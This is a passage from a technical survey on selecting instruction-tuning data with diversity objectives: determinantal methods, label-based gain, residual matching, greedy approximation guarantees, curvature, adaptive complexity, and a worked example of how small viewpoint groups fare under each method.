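The log-determinant can include quality inside the kernel. Chen and colleagues, who were selecting films and other items to recommend, set $L_{ij} = q_i q_j S_{ij}$, where $S$ holds the similarities. A better item gets a longer vector and so spans more volume, and its gain becomes $\log q_i^2 + \log d_i^2$, with $d_i$ now computed from $S$ alone. To make the balance adjustable, they change the gain to

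$$\theta\, q_i + (1-\theta) \log d_i^2.$$

After A is picked, the choice between the second egg question (score 8.8) and the condolence note (score 7.0) depends on $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.5$, the note wins by 3.50 to 3.24. At $\theta = 0.7$, the egg question wins by 5.46 to 4.90. The two tie at about $\theta = 0.56$.

With a high enough $\alpha$, the weighted sum still selects an exact copy of an example already chosen, because the copy keeps its quality score even though it adds no diversity. With the log-determinant, the copy's $d^2$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no quality score can make up for it unless $\theta$ is exactly 1.

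### Information gain over labels

*MIG* measures diversity with labels instead of distances between texts. A tagging model gives each example labels for things like its task and subject, and a scorer rates its quality. Each example then adds its quality score to the total of every label it carries. If $z_\ell$ is the total for label $\ell$, the value of the set is

$$E(S) = \sum_\ell \phi(z_\ell), \qquad \phi(z) = z^{0.8}.$$

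The exponent makes each further contribution to a label count for less. Suppose a rare label has a total of 5 and a common one has 100. An example with a score of 5 would add 2.69 through the rare label or 1.58 through the common one. This preference for rare labels is mild, and an example with more labels can outweigh it. An example of the same quality with two such common labels would add 3.17, more than the example with one rare label.

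The full method also connects labels whose names have a similarity of at least 0.9 and passes part of each contribution along these connections, so a label with well-covered neighbors counts as partly covered. In each round, the program estimates gains from the slope of $\phi$ at the current totals instead of recomputing the value of the set for every candidate.

A rare topic benefits only if it has its own label. On a pool of 939,000 examples, the researchers got their best average benchmark score with 4,531 labels and a lower one with 6,738. They note that very large label sets include outliers and low-quality labels. Choosing the label set by benchmark score may therefore merge or drop labels that would have identified small groups. The benchmarks they used cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and chat, and don't test for that loss.

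### Residual matching

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, start from the scores and reduce them as the set grows. Their method, Greedy Information Projection, gives each candidate $j$ a residual $w_j$, initially its quality score. It picks the candidate $s$ with the largest squared residual and then updates all the others:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \lambda \cos(j, s)\, w_s.$$

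With $\lambda = 0$, a pick doesn't change the remaining scores, so the method selects the highest-scoring requests. With $\lambda = 1$, the default, it subtracts the full overlap. In the four-request pool, picking A (score 9.0) lowers the second egg question's score from 8.8 to 8.8 − 0.95 × 9.0 = 0.25. The condolence note's score drops only from 7.0 to 6.1, so it is picked next. The second egg question, a near-copy of A, would be picked next only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.24.

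Taken literally, a rule that squares the residual can pick a bad near-duplicate. Suppose the pool also has a poor answer to the egg question, with a score of 1 and the same similarity of 0.95 to A. Picking A changes the poor answer's residual to 1 − 8.55 = −7.55, whose square is larger than that of 6.1, so the rule would pick the poor answer next. Its priority rose after a similar pick, which a submodular function doesn't allow. For a separate experiment on pretraining data, Dong and colleagues used a version that picks the largest residual without squaring, which avoids this problem.

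The starting scores affect which examples have a chance of being picked. Dong and colleagues tried two kinds for instruction data. One is the sum of four GPT-4o ratings, for coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and difficulty. The other, which needs no judge, is the sum of a candidate's similarities to everything in the pool, so typical examples start with higher scores than unusual ones. The researchers acknowledge that the method may underrepresent examples that the scores undervalue.

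### A language model as the selector

*Add-One-In* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a language model's judgment. Each prompt contains 20 randomly drawn examples from the chosen set and 20 from the remaining pool. The model picks the candidate it judges would add most to the set in both response quality and diversity, answering with a letter and a justification. The program adds that candidate and draws new samples for the next round.

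A language model might distinguish two opposing arguments on the same topic that an embedding would place close together, but Li and colleagues do not test this. The model can also compare a candidate with only the 20 chosen examples in the prompt. Once the set holds 9,000 examples, each has about a 0.2% chance of being included, so a candidate that duplicates just one of them will almost never appear in the same prompt as its duplicate.

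Random sampling can leave out many candidates. For 9,000 picks from Alpaca's 52,000 examples, only about 2% of the unchosen examples would never be sampled. For 10,000 picks from a million, about 82% would be missed, including most examples of any rare request.

### Round-robin selection

The round-robin rule from the previous section picks for each target example in turn, without penalizing similarity between picks. Facility location penalizes repetition, and it can also pick for a set of targets if the sum runs over the targets instead of the whole pool. However, *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* reports that it saturated after about ten picks on a small target set. Once every target had a close match, the remaining gains were near zero, so the later picks were effectively random, and the results were worse than with top-k selection. Round-robin selection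 doesn't saturate in this way, because each new round gives every target its next-closest candidate.

### Running the loop on a million examples

Plain greedy selection computes a gain for nearly every candidate in every round. For 10,000 picks from a million examples, that is about 10 billion gains. With facility location, each gain is a sum over a million examples, which brings the total to about $10^{16}$ comparisons. Storing all pairwise similarities to avoid recomputing them would take 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

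Lazy greedy usually finds the same set as plain greedy with far fewer calculations. As Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014) explain in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy*, if $f$ is submodular, a candidate's gain never rises as the set grows, so an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. The program sorts candidates by their old gains and recomputes only the one at the top. Suppose the top three gains are 14, 12 and 9. If the first falls to 13, it still beats the upper limits of all the others, so the program can add that candidate without checking them. If it falls to 11, the program moves that candidate down the list and recomputes the one with 12. The savings depend on the data, and in the worst case there are none. Lazy greedy can also miss the best candidate in Greedy Information Projection, where a candidate's priority can rise.

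The same trick works for the log-determinant. *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (2022) combines it with Chen and colleagues' update. In the best case, the running time grows with $n + k^2$ instead of $nk$, where $n$ is the pool size and $k$ the budget. For 1,000 picks from a million examples, that means roughly 2 million updates instead of a billion.

Stochastic greedy saves more by looking at only a random sample of candidates in each round. The sample size is

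$$\frac{n}{k} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a closer match to plain greedy selection. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a pool of a million and 10,000 picks, each round considers about 460 candidates. The whole run computes 4.6 million gains instead of 10 billion, and this total doesn't depend on the budget. In tests on 5,875 voice recordings and 10,000 small images, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues found that the chosen sets were worth practically as much as those from lazy greedy.

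Sampling can produce a set with nearly the same total value as plain greedy selection and still miss a particular rare example. An unchosen example has about a 1% chance of never appearing in a sample at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and about a 10% chance at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Even at 0.01, it appears in only four or five rounds on average, and to be chosen it must have the largest gain in one of those samples. Plain greedy selection would evaluate it in all 10,000 rounds.

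The approximate work for 10,000 picks from a million examples is as follows.

| Method | Main work |
|---|---|
| k-center selection or graph cut | 10 billion similarities |
| Greedy Information Projection, without stored similarities | 10 billion similarities |
| Facility location, plain greedy | $10^{16}$ comparisons |
| Facility location, stochastic greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $4.6 \times 10^{12}$ comparisons |
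| Log-determinant, with the fast update | 10 billion similarities and $5 \times 10^{13}$ further multiplications |
| Label-based information gain | 10 billion gains, each over a few labels |
| Language model as selector | 10,000 model calls with 40 examples each |

k-center selection and graph cut need little work because each new pick requires only one comparison with every remaining candidate. The log-determinant also needs memory for the lists $c_i$, about 40 gigabytes at this size. Wang and colleagues describe it as feasible for pools of several hundred thousand examples.

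Splitting the pool across processors also reduces the time, but it makes each pick less dependent on earlier ones. Dong and colleagues split a pool of 1.69 million pieces of web text across eight processors, and each processor chose its share from its own part. Picks on one processor don't lower the residuals on another, so up to eight copies of the same text could be selected, one from each part.

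The greedy loop often takes up only a small part of the total computing time. Bukharin and colleagues combined lazy greedy, random sampling and parallel processing, and chose 10,000 examples in about nine and a half minutes on one A100 processor, given the embeddings and scores. Training on those examples took 48 minutes on eight A100s. Label-based selection can be much faster. On the pool of 939,000 examples, *MIG* reports sampling about 190 times faster than QDIT, though a tagger and a scorer must first process every example. For the gradient-based graph cut, choosing 1,350 examples from 270,000 took less than one processor-hour, compared with about 304 for the warm-up training and 48 for the gradients.

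## What can be proved about greedy and one-shot selection

Theorems about selection compare the set a method chooses with the best possible set of the same size. Nobody can find that best set by checking them all, since even a pool of 52,000 examples has about 23 trillion subsets of size three. The main theorem covers functions that are submodular and also monotone, meaning that a larger set never has a lower value:

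$$f(A) \le f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B.$$

Every marginal gain is then zero or more. The theorem also assumes that the empty set has a value of zero.

Facility location meets these conditions if no similarity is negative. Its marginal gain is the sum of the improvements in each pool example's best match, none of which is negative. As the set grows, the best matches can only get closer, so there is less room for improvement. The label-based value in *MIG* meets the conditions for a similar reason, because $z^{0.8}$ rises more and more slowly as $z$ grows.

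### The greedy guarantee

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved that greedy selection always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value for a monotone submodular function. The proof is short. Let $O$ be the best set of size $k$ and $S_i$ the greedy set after $i$ picks. Adding all of $O$ to $S_i$ gives a set worth at least $f(O)$, by monotonicity. By submodularity, the $k$ examples in $O$ together add no more than the sum of their separate gains, and none of those gains exceeds the gain of the next greedy pick. Therefore

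$$f(O) - f(S_i) \;\le\; k\,\bigl[f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)\bigr].$$

Each pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, so after $k$ picks the gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k f(O) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{e}\, f(O).$$

If greedy selection continues, the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate, so a greedy set of 20,000 examples has at least 86% of the value of the best set of 10,000.

Greedy selection can miss the best set even in a small case. Let a set's value be the number of topics it covers, out of four. Example X covers topics 1 and 2, Y covers 3 and 4, and Z covers 2 and 3. Each adds two topics at the start, so greedy selection may pick Z first. Either remaining example then adds only one topic, so the greedy pair covers three topics, while X and Y together cover all four. This is 75% of the best value, which is the theorem's lower bound for a budget of two.

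The missing quarter is one whole topic rather than a slightly worse match on every topic. A group of people can be left out in the same way. If the group's examples account for 5% of the facility location value, a set worth 95% of the best can omit all of them, and the best set might too. The theorem also concerns only the value of $f$. Like the other results on submodular selection below, it doesn't predict how a model trained on the chosen examples will behave.

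More computation barely improves the guarantee. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) considered trying every group of $q$ starting examples and completing each one greedily. With a budget of ten, trying each example as the starting point ($q = 1$) raises the guarantee from 65.1% to 68.8%, but takes roughly $n$ times as much computation for a pool of $n$ examples. With a budget of 10,000, the gain is less than 0.004 percentage points. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee more with the same order of computation.

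A construction in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li, Liu and Vondrák, 2020) helps to explain why. Part of the pool consists of many hidden groups of $k$ examples. One complete group is worth almost 1, while $k$ examples spread evenly over the groups are worth only $1 - 1/e$. An algorithm that doesn't know the groups will almost always query evenly spread sets. The value of such a set depends only on its size, so the algorithm can't learn from the answers which examples belong together, and finding a group would take exponentially many queries.

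Even when the formula for $f$ is known, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ in general unless P = NP (meaning every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward, 2013) cites Feige's proof of this limit.

These guarantees describe the worst case, and greedy selection usually does much better. The method in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) picks fine-tuning examples from each batch by matching gradients. The method's objective is only approximately submodular, so the guarantee weakens to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value. Here $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the ratio of the sum of several examples' separate gains to their joint gain, and it equals 1 for a submodular function. In an exhaustive check, the guarantee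 was only 7% of the best value, while greedy selection averaged 99.99%.

### How far top-k selection can fall

Top-k selection has no comparable guarantee, even when it ranks examples by the function being maximized. For example, suppose a pool has $k$ copies of one example worth 1, plus $k-1$ different examples worth slightly less than 1 each, and a set's value is the total worth of its distinct examples. Top-k selection picks the $k$ copies, for a total of 1. Greedy selection picks one copy and then the $k-1$ different examples, for a total of almost $k$.

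So top-k selection can fall to about $1/k$ of the best value, which is 0.01% with a budget of 10,000. It can't fall below $1/k$ because the chosen set always includes the most valuable single example, and no set of $k$ examples is worth more than $k$ times as much as that example.

A random draw escapes this trap. With $k = 10$, ten random picks from the 19 examples are worth about 5.7 on average.

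Top-k selection can fail in the same way under facility location. Suppose a pool has ten unrelated topics, one with 100 identical examples and the others with 99 each. On its own, each example in the largest topic has a value of 100, and every other example has a value of 99. With a budget of ten, top-k selection therefore takes all ten examples from the largest topic, which has only one more copy than the others, and gets a total value of 100. Greedy selection takes one example from each topic and gets 991.

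### Curvature

Ranking works better when examples overlap less. Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes (2013), in *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions*, use a standard measure of this called curvature:

$$c = 1 - \min_{j \in V} \frac{\Delta(j \mid V \setminus \{j\})}{f(\{j\})}.$$

The fraction is the value an example adds to a set that already holds every other example, divided by the example's value alone. If $c = 0.2$, every example adds at least 80% of its value alone, no matter what else the set contains. If $c = 0$, a set's value is the sum of its members' values.

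It follows that, for any set $X$,

$$(1-c) \sum_{j \in X} f(\{j\}) \;\le\; f(X) \;\le\; \sum_{j \in X} f(\{j\}).$$

Now let $T$ be the top-k set. Its single-example values have the largest possible sum, so

$$f(T) \;\ge\; (1-c)\sum_{j \in T} f(\{j\}) \;\ge\; (1-c)\sum_{j \in O} f(\{j\}) \;\ge\; (1-c)\, f(O).$$

Ranking is therefore nearly as good as any other method when $c$ is close to zero. Low curvature also raises the greedy guarantee to $(1 - e^{-c})/c$. Sviridenko and colleagues found more complicated algorithms with guarantees arbitrarily close to $1 - c/e$ and proved that no method can guarantee more with a feasible number of queries.

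| Curvature | Top-k guarantee | Greedy guarantee | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 79% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 66% | 67% |
| 1 | $1/k$ | 63% | 63% |

For facility location on a real pool, curvature is almost always close to 1. Once every other example is in the set, adding $j$ improves only the match for $j$ itself, by at most 1. In a pool of 52,000 with an average similarity of 0.1, $j$ alone is worth about 5,200, so the guarantee for ranking is below 0.02%. A single pair of exact duplicates brings the guarantee down to $1/k$ in any pool, because the second copy adds nothing. *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (2017) similarly objects that functions used in practice are often far from additive, so curvature fails to explain why greedy selection does so well on them.

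A developer can get a more useful guarantee by checking the chosen set $T$ afterward. The best set can't be worth more than the sum of the top $k$ single-example values, so dividing $f(T)$ by that sum gives a lower bound on the fraction of the best value that $T$ achieves. In the four-request pool from the first section, facility location ranks the two egg questions highest. Together they are worth 2.20, and their separate values add up to 4.30, so the pair is guaranteed to achieve at least 51% of the best value. It actually achieves 72%, since the best pair is worth 3.05.

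Curvature is low when the objective is mostly a sum of separate scores with a small penalty for overlap. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) proves that curvature is at most $2\lambda$ for a graph cut in which an example's relevance is its total similarity to the pool. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ranking examples by their individual values reaches at least 80% of the best value, and greedy selection reaches at least 91%.

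These results assume that a program can evaluate $f$ on any set. If it has only the values of randomly drawn sets, it can estimate each example's average gain and keep the $k$ examples with the highest estimates. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) gives a guarantee of about $(1-c)^2$ for this rule, or 25% at $c = 0.5$. The best possible guarantee from such samples is $(1-c)/(1+c-c^2)$, which is 40% at the same curvature.

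### How many rounds a good selection needs

Greedy selection must finish one pick before it can evaluate the next. *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) measures this dependence in rounds. In each round, an algorithm can query the values of many sets at once, but no query may depend on another answer from the same round. The adaptive complexity of a problem is the number of rounds needed to guarantee a constant fraction of the best value, such as one-third, however large the pool. Greedy selection uses $k$ rounds to pick $k$ examples, and ranking examples by their individual values uses one.

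Balkanski and Singer proved that an algorithm needs roughly $\log n$ rounds to guarantee a constant fraction of the best value. With fewer than about $\log n / \log\log n$ rounds, it can't guarantee even $1/\log n$ of the best value. In their construction, the most valuable examples are hidden inside nested layers of decoys, each smaller than the one around it. All large sets have the same value, and a small set contains too few examples from the inner layers to tell those layers apart, so each round can reveal only the outermost remaining layer. No one-round method, even one much more elaborate than top-k selection, can therefore have a general guarantee of this kind.

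However, this result is informative only for very large pools. For one round, the theorem limits the guarantee to $4 (\log n)^2 / n^{1/4}$ times the best value. With a million examples and natural logarithms, this limit is about 24 times the best value, so it rules out nothing. It drops below the best value only for pools of several hundred trillion examples. The example with $k$ copies is more relevant in practice because it works for pools of any size, but it applies only to ranking.

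The size limit makes rounds necessary. Without a size limit, a random subset that includes each example with probability one-half gets at least a quarter of the best value on average for any submodular function that is never negative, according to *Universal set families for maximization of nonnegative submodular and XOS functions* (Chekuri, Ueltzen and Vondrák, 2026).

Algorithms with about $\log n$ rounds can nearly match greedy selection. The greedy proof only requires each pick to close $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the optimum, so an algorithm can add a block of examples at once if their average gain is high enough. The algorithm in Ene and Nguyễn (2018), *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, draws random blocks from the remaining pool and adds a block if its gain per example is close to the target. Otherwise many of the remaining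 candidates must have low expected gains, and the algorithm discards them. It guarantees $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$ of the optimal value in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n / \varepsilon^2$. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2018), in *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint*, reached a similar guarantee in about $\log n \cdot \log k$ rounds for a wider class of constraints that includes group quotas.

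The constants are again a problem. Ene and Nguyễn set the block size to $\varepsilon^2 k / (100 \ln n)$, which is less than one example when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the budget $k$ is 10,000 and the pool size $n$ is a million. Getting very close to the greedy guarantee also takes many more rounds. Li, Liu and Vondrák proved that the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ until $\varepsilon$ falls to around $1/\log n$, and that it keeps growing as $\varepsilon$ shrinks further.

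These lower bounds assume $f$ is a black box that returns only the values of sets. A program that runs facility location on stored embeddings can read every similarity directly, so the bounds don't rule out a faster method in that case. The number of rounds matters more when each evaluation of $f$ is slow. Balkanski and Singer give the example of asking crowdworkers to judge how well a subset represents a dataset. Ten thousand rounds would be impractical, though the workers could judge many subsets in parallel.

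### Objectives outside the main theorem

Graph cut is submodular as long as the similarities aren't negative. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* adds 1 to each cosine, so none is negative. The change doesn't affect the picks, because it lowers the gain of every remaining candidate by the same amount.

But graph cut is not always monotone. In the four-request pool, with the first section's penalty, adding B, the second egg question, to the set of A, C and D lowers its value from 19.6 to 19.2. According to *Submodlib*, a graph cut whose relevance is total similarity to the pool is monotone for $\lambda$ below 0.5 and not monotone above.

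Without monotonicity, greedy selection can do as badly as ranking. Suppose ten specialized examples have a relevance of 1 each and no overlap with one another. One broad example has a relevance of 1.01 but overlaps with all of them, at a penalty of 1 per pair. With a budget of ten, greedy selection picks the broad example first. Each specialized example then adds nothing, so the final value is 1.01 instead of the 10 that the specialized examples would give together.

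Other algorithms have guarantees here, provided $f$ is never negative. Kulik, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report in *If it is Good Then Drop it* that the best known factor is about 0.40, and that guaranteeing more than about 0.478 would take exponentially many evaluations of $f$. One faster method guarantees about 0.385 with a number of evaluations proportional to $n + k^2$. The query-based graph cut uses the ordinary greedy loop, so none of these figures applies to it.

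The log-determinant has a similar problem. When the similarity matrix has 1s on its diagonal, every gain is zero or negative, so "63% of the best value" has no useful meaning. Sviridenko and colleagues note that the function is monotone if all the matrix's eigenvalues are at least 1. Adding the identity matrix ensures this, so the greedy guarantee applies, but it also makes it possible to pick exact copies. After the first pick, a copy has a gain of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for an unrelated example.

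k-center selection needs its own proof because distance-based objectives can break submodularity. *Vis-DSS* (2018), a toolkit for summarizing image collections, gives the smallest distance between any two chosen examples as a case. Adding position 2 to the set {0, 10} lowers that distance from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Adding it to {0, 1, 10} costs nothing, because the smallest distance there is already 1. The marginal gain has risen as the set grew.

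K-center selection guarantees a covering radius at most twice the smallest possible. Let $r$ be the distance from the worst-covered example to its nearest pick after $k$ picks. Each pick was at least $r$ from the earlier ones, since the program always takes the farthest example. The picks and the worst-covered example are therefore $k+1$ points, all at least $r$ apart. Any choice of $k$ centers must assign two of these points to the same center, and at least one of them is $r/2$ or more from that center. So no choice can have a radius below $r/2$.

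The last step relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for Euclidean distance but not for "one minus cosine", where the factor is 4 instead of 2. Unlike a guarantee on a total, this one applies to every example in the pool, even one unlike all the others. But the guaranteed radius is small only if the best possible radius is small. If the pool has more isolated examples than the budget allows us to select, even the best set leaves some of them far from every chosen example.

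## Which small groups survive: a worked example

A guarantee about total value or covering radius does not determine which examples are selected. This worked example uses an invented pool of 100 examples, small enough to check by hand. The pool has three mainstream subtopics, A1, A2 and A3, with 30 examples each, and a minority viewpoint, B, with eight. The last two examples, R and G, resemble nothing else in the pool. R is a valid but rare request, and G is garbage, such as an answer cut off mid-sentence. The selection budget is five examples.

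| Pair of examples | Similarity |
|---|---|
| An example and itself | 1 |
| Two examples in the same subtopic, or two in B | 0.9 |
| Two examples in different A subtopics | 0.6 |
| One example in A and one in B | 0.2 |
| R or G and any other example | 0.1 |

Real groups are never this uniform, so the exact thresholds below apply only to this pool.

### The one-shot picks

Suppose a judge gives every A example 8.1 out of ten, every B example 8.0, and R and G 7.0 each. Top-k selection takes five A examples. The 0.1-point gap is enough to exclude every B example until the budget exceeds 90.

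A random draw misses B with probability

$$\frac{92}{100}\cdot\frac{91}{99}\cdot\frac{90}{98}\cdot\frac{89}{97}\cdot\frac{88}{96} \approx 0.65.$$

It would take a budget of 25 to have a 90% chance of including anything from B.

A threshold scan with a similarity limit of 0.9 does better. After taking an A1 example, it skips the rest of A1 and soon reaches A2, A3, B and one of the isolated examples. With a limit of 0.95, it would skip nothing and return the same five A examples as top-k selection.

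The result of clustering depends on how the program divides the budget among clusters. With five clusters, the best k-means solution puts R and G together, so one pick per cluster gives A1, A2, A3, B and either R or G. If picks are instead proportional to cluster size, B's share is 0.4 picks, which rounds to zero.

### The greedy picks

Facility location starts with an A example, say from A1. The table shows how much one more example from each group would add at each pick.

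| Group | Pick 1 | Pick 2 | Pick 3 | Pick 4 | Pick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **64.9** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 64.9 | **9.1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 64.9 | 9.1 | **9.1** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 25.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | **5.7** | 0.1 |
| R or G | 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

B comes fourth, so cutting the budget from five to three removes it. A better search wouldn't keep B, because A1, A2 and A3 together are worth 83.1, the highest value any three examples can reach. The best set of three that includes B is worth 79.7.

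k-center selection uses distances, here one minus the similarity. Starting from A1, the isolated examples are 0.9 away, B is 0.8 away and the other A subtopics are 0.4 away. The program therefore takes R and G, then B, then an example from A2 or A3. With a budget of three, it would keep the garbage and drop B. The log-determinant gives the same mix of groups at a budget of five.

If relevance in graph cut is total similarity to the pool, an A example has a relevance of 64.9 and a B example 25.5. Because of this gap, graph cut includes a B example among the five only when the similarity penalty $\lambda$ exceeds about 10, well past the 0.5 at which the function stops being monotone.

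| Method | From A | From B | R and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw, on average | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Threshold scan, limit 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Five clusters, one pick each | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clusters, proportional shares | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Facility location | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| k-center or log-determinant | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Graph cut, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping B. Picking one example per cluster is one-shot and keeps it, but graph cut is greedy and leaves it out.

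A quality score can also keep B out of a greedy selection. After the three A picks, B's facility location gain is 5.6 higher than that of another A example. In the weighted sum that Bukharin and colleagues use, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and no rescaling, the judge would have to score B 2.4 points below A to cancel this advantage. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a gap of just over 0.6 points is enough.

Iyer (2026) ran a similar test in *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection*, using synthetic points in large, medium and small clusters plus isolated outliers. A minority coverage of 1 means the small clusters made up the same share of the selection as of the pool.

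| Objective | Minority coverage | Share of picks that were outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.95 | 24% |
| Graph cut | 0.51 | 41% |
| Log-determinant | 1.89 | 36% |

The methods rank in the same order for minority coverage as they do in the invented pool, but graph cut's outlier rate is different. Iyer placed some outliers near the center of the space, where they may have had high total similarity to the other points. Outliers also did worse in a 48-point example in *Submodlib*, where facility location picked the outlier last of ten and would have missed it with a smaller budget.

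*Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) notes that determinant methods favor the boundary of the data. It also argues that covering an embedding space can underrepresent tasks with few examples.

### How large a group must be

Suppose a group has $m$ examples with similarity $s$ to each other and $b$ to their nearest chosen example. If its members don't improve the match of anything outside the group, the facility location gain from its first pick is

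$$(1-b) + (m-1)(s-b).$$

For B, this is $0.7m + 0.1$. B needs a gain above 9.1 to be picked before the second A subtopic. Its gain is 8.5 with 12 examples and 9.2 with 13, so B needs at least 13 examples to survive a budget of two or three.

Below that point, B's size hardly affects its rank. B comes fourth with two to twelve examples, and a thirteenth moves it to second because the A subtopics tie with each other.

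B can be much smaller than a subtopic of 30 because the first A pick already represents the other A subtopics fairly well. The size B needs also depends on how similar its members are to each other. If they expressed their view in more varied ways, with a similarity of only 0.5, B would need 29 examples. A minority whose members word their view differently is therefore at a disadvantage compared with an equally large one whose members use nearly the same words.

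The size a group needs to be selected also depends on the objective. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) analyzes objectives that raise each example's distance to its nearest center to a power $z$ and add up the results. Small powers are more robust to outliers, and very large ones turn the objective into k-center. In the invented pool, $z = 1$ is the same as facility location. With $z = 2$, the second A subtopic would reduce the total by 4.51 and B by 5.05, so B, which has only eight examples, moves up to second place. From $z = 18$, the isolated examples also overtake B. An intermediate power can therefore favor a small group over both a large subtopic and a lone outlier.

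### Whether B is entitled to a place

Under the standard in *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019), a choice of $k$ centers for $n$ examples is unfair to any group of $n/k$ examples that would all be closer to the same unchosen center than to their nearest chosen one. *Check, Please* (2026) also uses $n/k$, as the quota for one center.

Here the quota is 100/5 = 20 examples, so each A subtopic qualifies for a pick and B doesn't. The k-center picks fail this test because they leave 30 A examples without a representative from their own subtopic. Five A examples pass if they include all three subtopics, even though none of the picks come from B. B qualifies for a pick once the budget reaches 13, and R would qualify only if the budget covered the whole pool. Chen, Fain and colleagues list robustness to outliers as an advantage of the rule, but the same property means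 a valid rare case doesn't qualify for a pick.

By this standard, facility location overrepresents B, which makes up 8% of the pool but 20% of the picks. A drops from 90% to 60%, while the isolated example rises from 1% to 20%. Giving B extra weight makes sense if the model should learn at least one response of each kind, but not if the selected data should reflect how common each view is.

The distortion shrinks as the budget grows, but the selection starts to depend on how ties are broken. After six picks, every group has a representative and every remaining example has a gain of 0.1. *Submodlib* breaks ties by taking the first best example it encounters. With a budget of 20 and a file sorted by group, the last 14 picks all come from A1. Breaking ties at random would give B about two of the 20 places.

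### Changing the embedding

These results depend on the similarities, which come from an embedding model the developer chose. Suppose the examples in B argue against the view in A1, and a different embedding mostly captures the subject. B's similarity might then be 0.85 to A1 and 0.6 to A2 and A3.

Facility location still takes A1, A2 and A3 first. But B's gain is now $0.15 + 7 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, while R and G each have a gain of 0.9, so it takes R and G for the last two places. The selection therefore includes the garbage and none of the eight people who disagree. k-center selection makes the same choice.

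A third embedding might keep B at 0.2 from all of A but place the A subtopics close together, with a similarity of 0.85. The gain from a second A subtopic then falls from 9.1 to 1.6, so the algorithm picks B second, and B survives a budget of two. The texts and the algorithm are the same in all three cases.

Studies that swap embeddings usually measure benchmark performance. *Data-DPO* (2026) replaced its embedding model in a test on visual instruction data and still beat random selection by 5 to 7 points at three budgets. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) tried several embedding models on subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca and found that its method worked with all of them. Neither result shows that the same groups remained in the data when the embedding model changed. In the invented pool, a benchmark containing only A questions could give similar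 scores whether or not B was in the training set.

Bukharin and colleagues used a single sentence-embedding model and left the effect of other similarity measures to future work. Even with fixed embeddings, a developer can change how distances between examples are measured. The greedy method in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) weights distances by proximity and by local density, so it can favor one of two examples that are equally far from the chosen set.

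### Rare or wrong

R and G have the same similarity to every other example, so swapping them leaves the table of similarities unchanged. A method that uses only those similarities therefore has no basis for choosing between them. Facility location has room for only one of them, so the choice depends on how it breaks ties.

Removing outliers first doesn't solve this. *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) defines outliers as the $z$ examples farthest from their nearest neighbors (here $z$ is a count, not a power). With $z = 2$, this rule removes both R and G. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) instead samples from the farthest examples, because the single farthest one is very likely to be an outlier. After A1, the ten farthest examples in the invented pool are R, G and all of B, so a random pick among them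 has an 80% chance of coming from B. This helps a small group like B, but R and G are still equally likely to be picked.

Iyer's own remedy has the same limit. It counts an example only as far as both the chosen set and the rest of the pool represent it:

$$g(S) = \sum_{v \in V} \min\!\left(\max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(s,v),\; \max_{s \notin S} \text{sim}(s,v)\right).$$

Picking from B raises the contribution of all eight members from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 5.6. Picking R or G adds nothing, because nothing left in the pool resembles it. In Iyer's synthetic test, this version of facility location halved the outlier rate to 12% and raised minority coverage to 1.45. But the isolated points in that test were noise by design, so it couldn't measure how many valid rare cases the method would lose.

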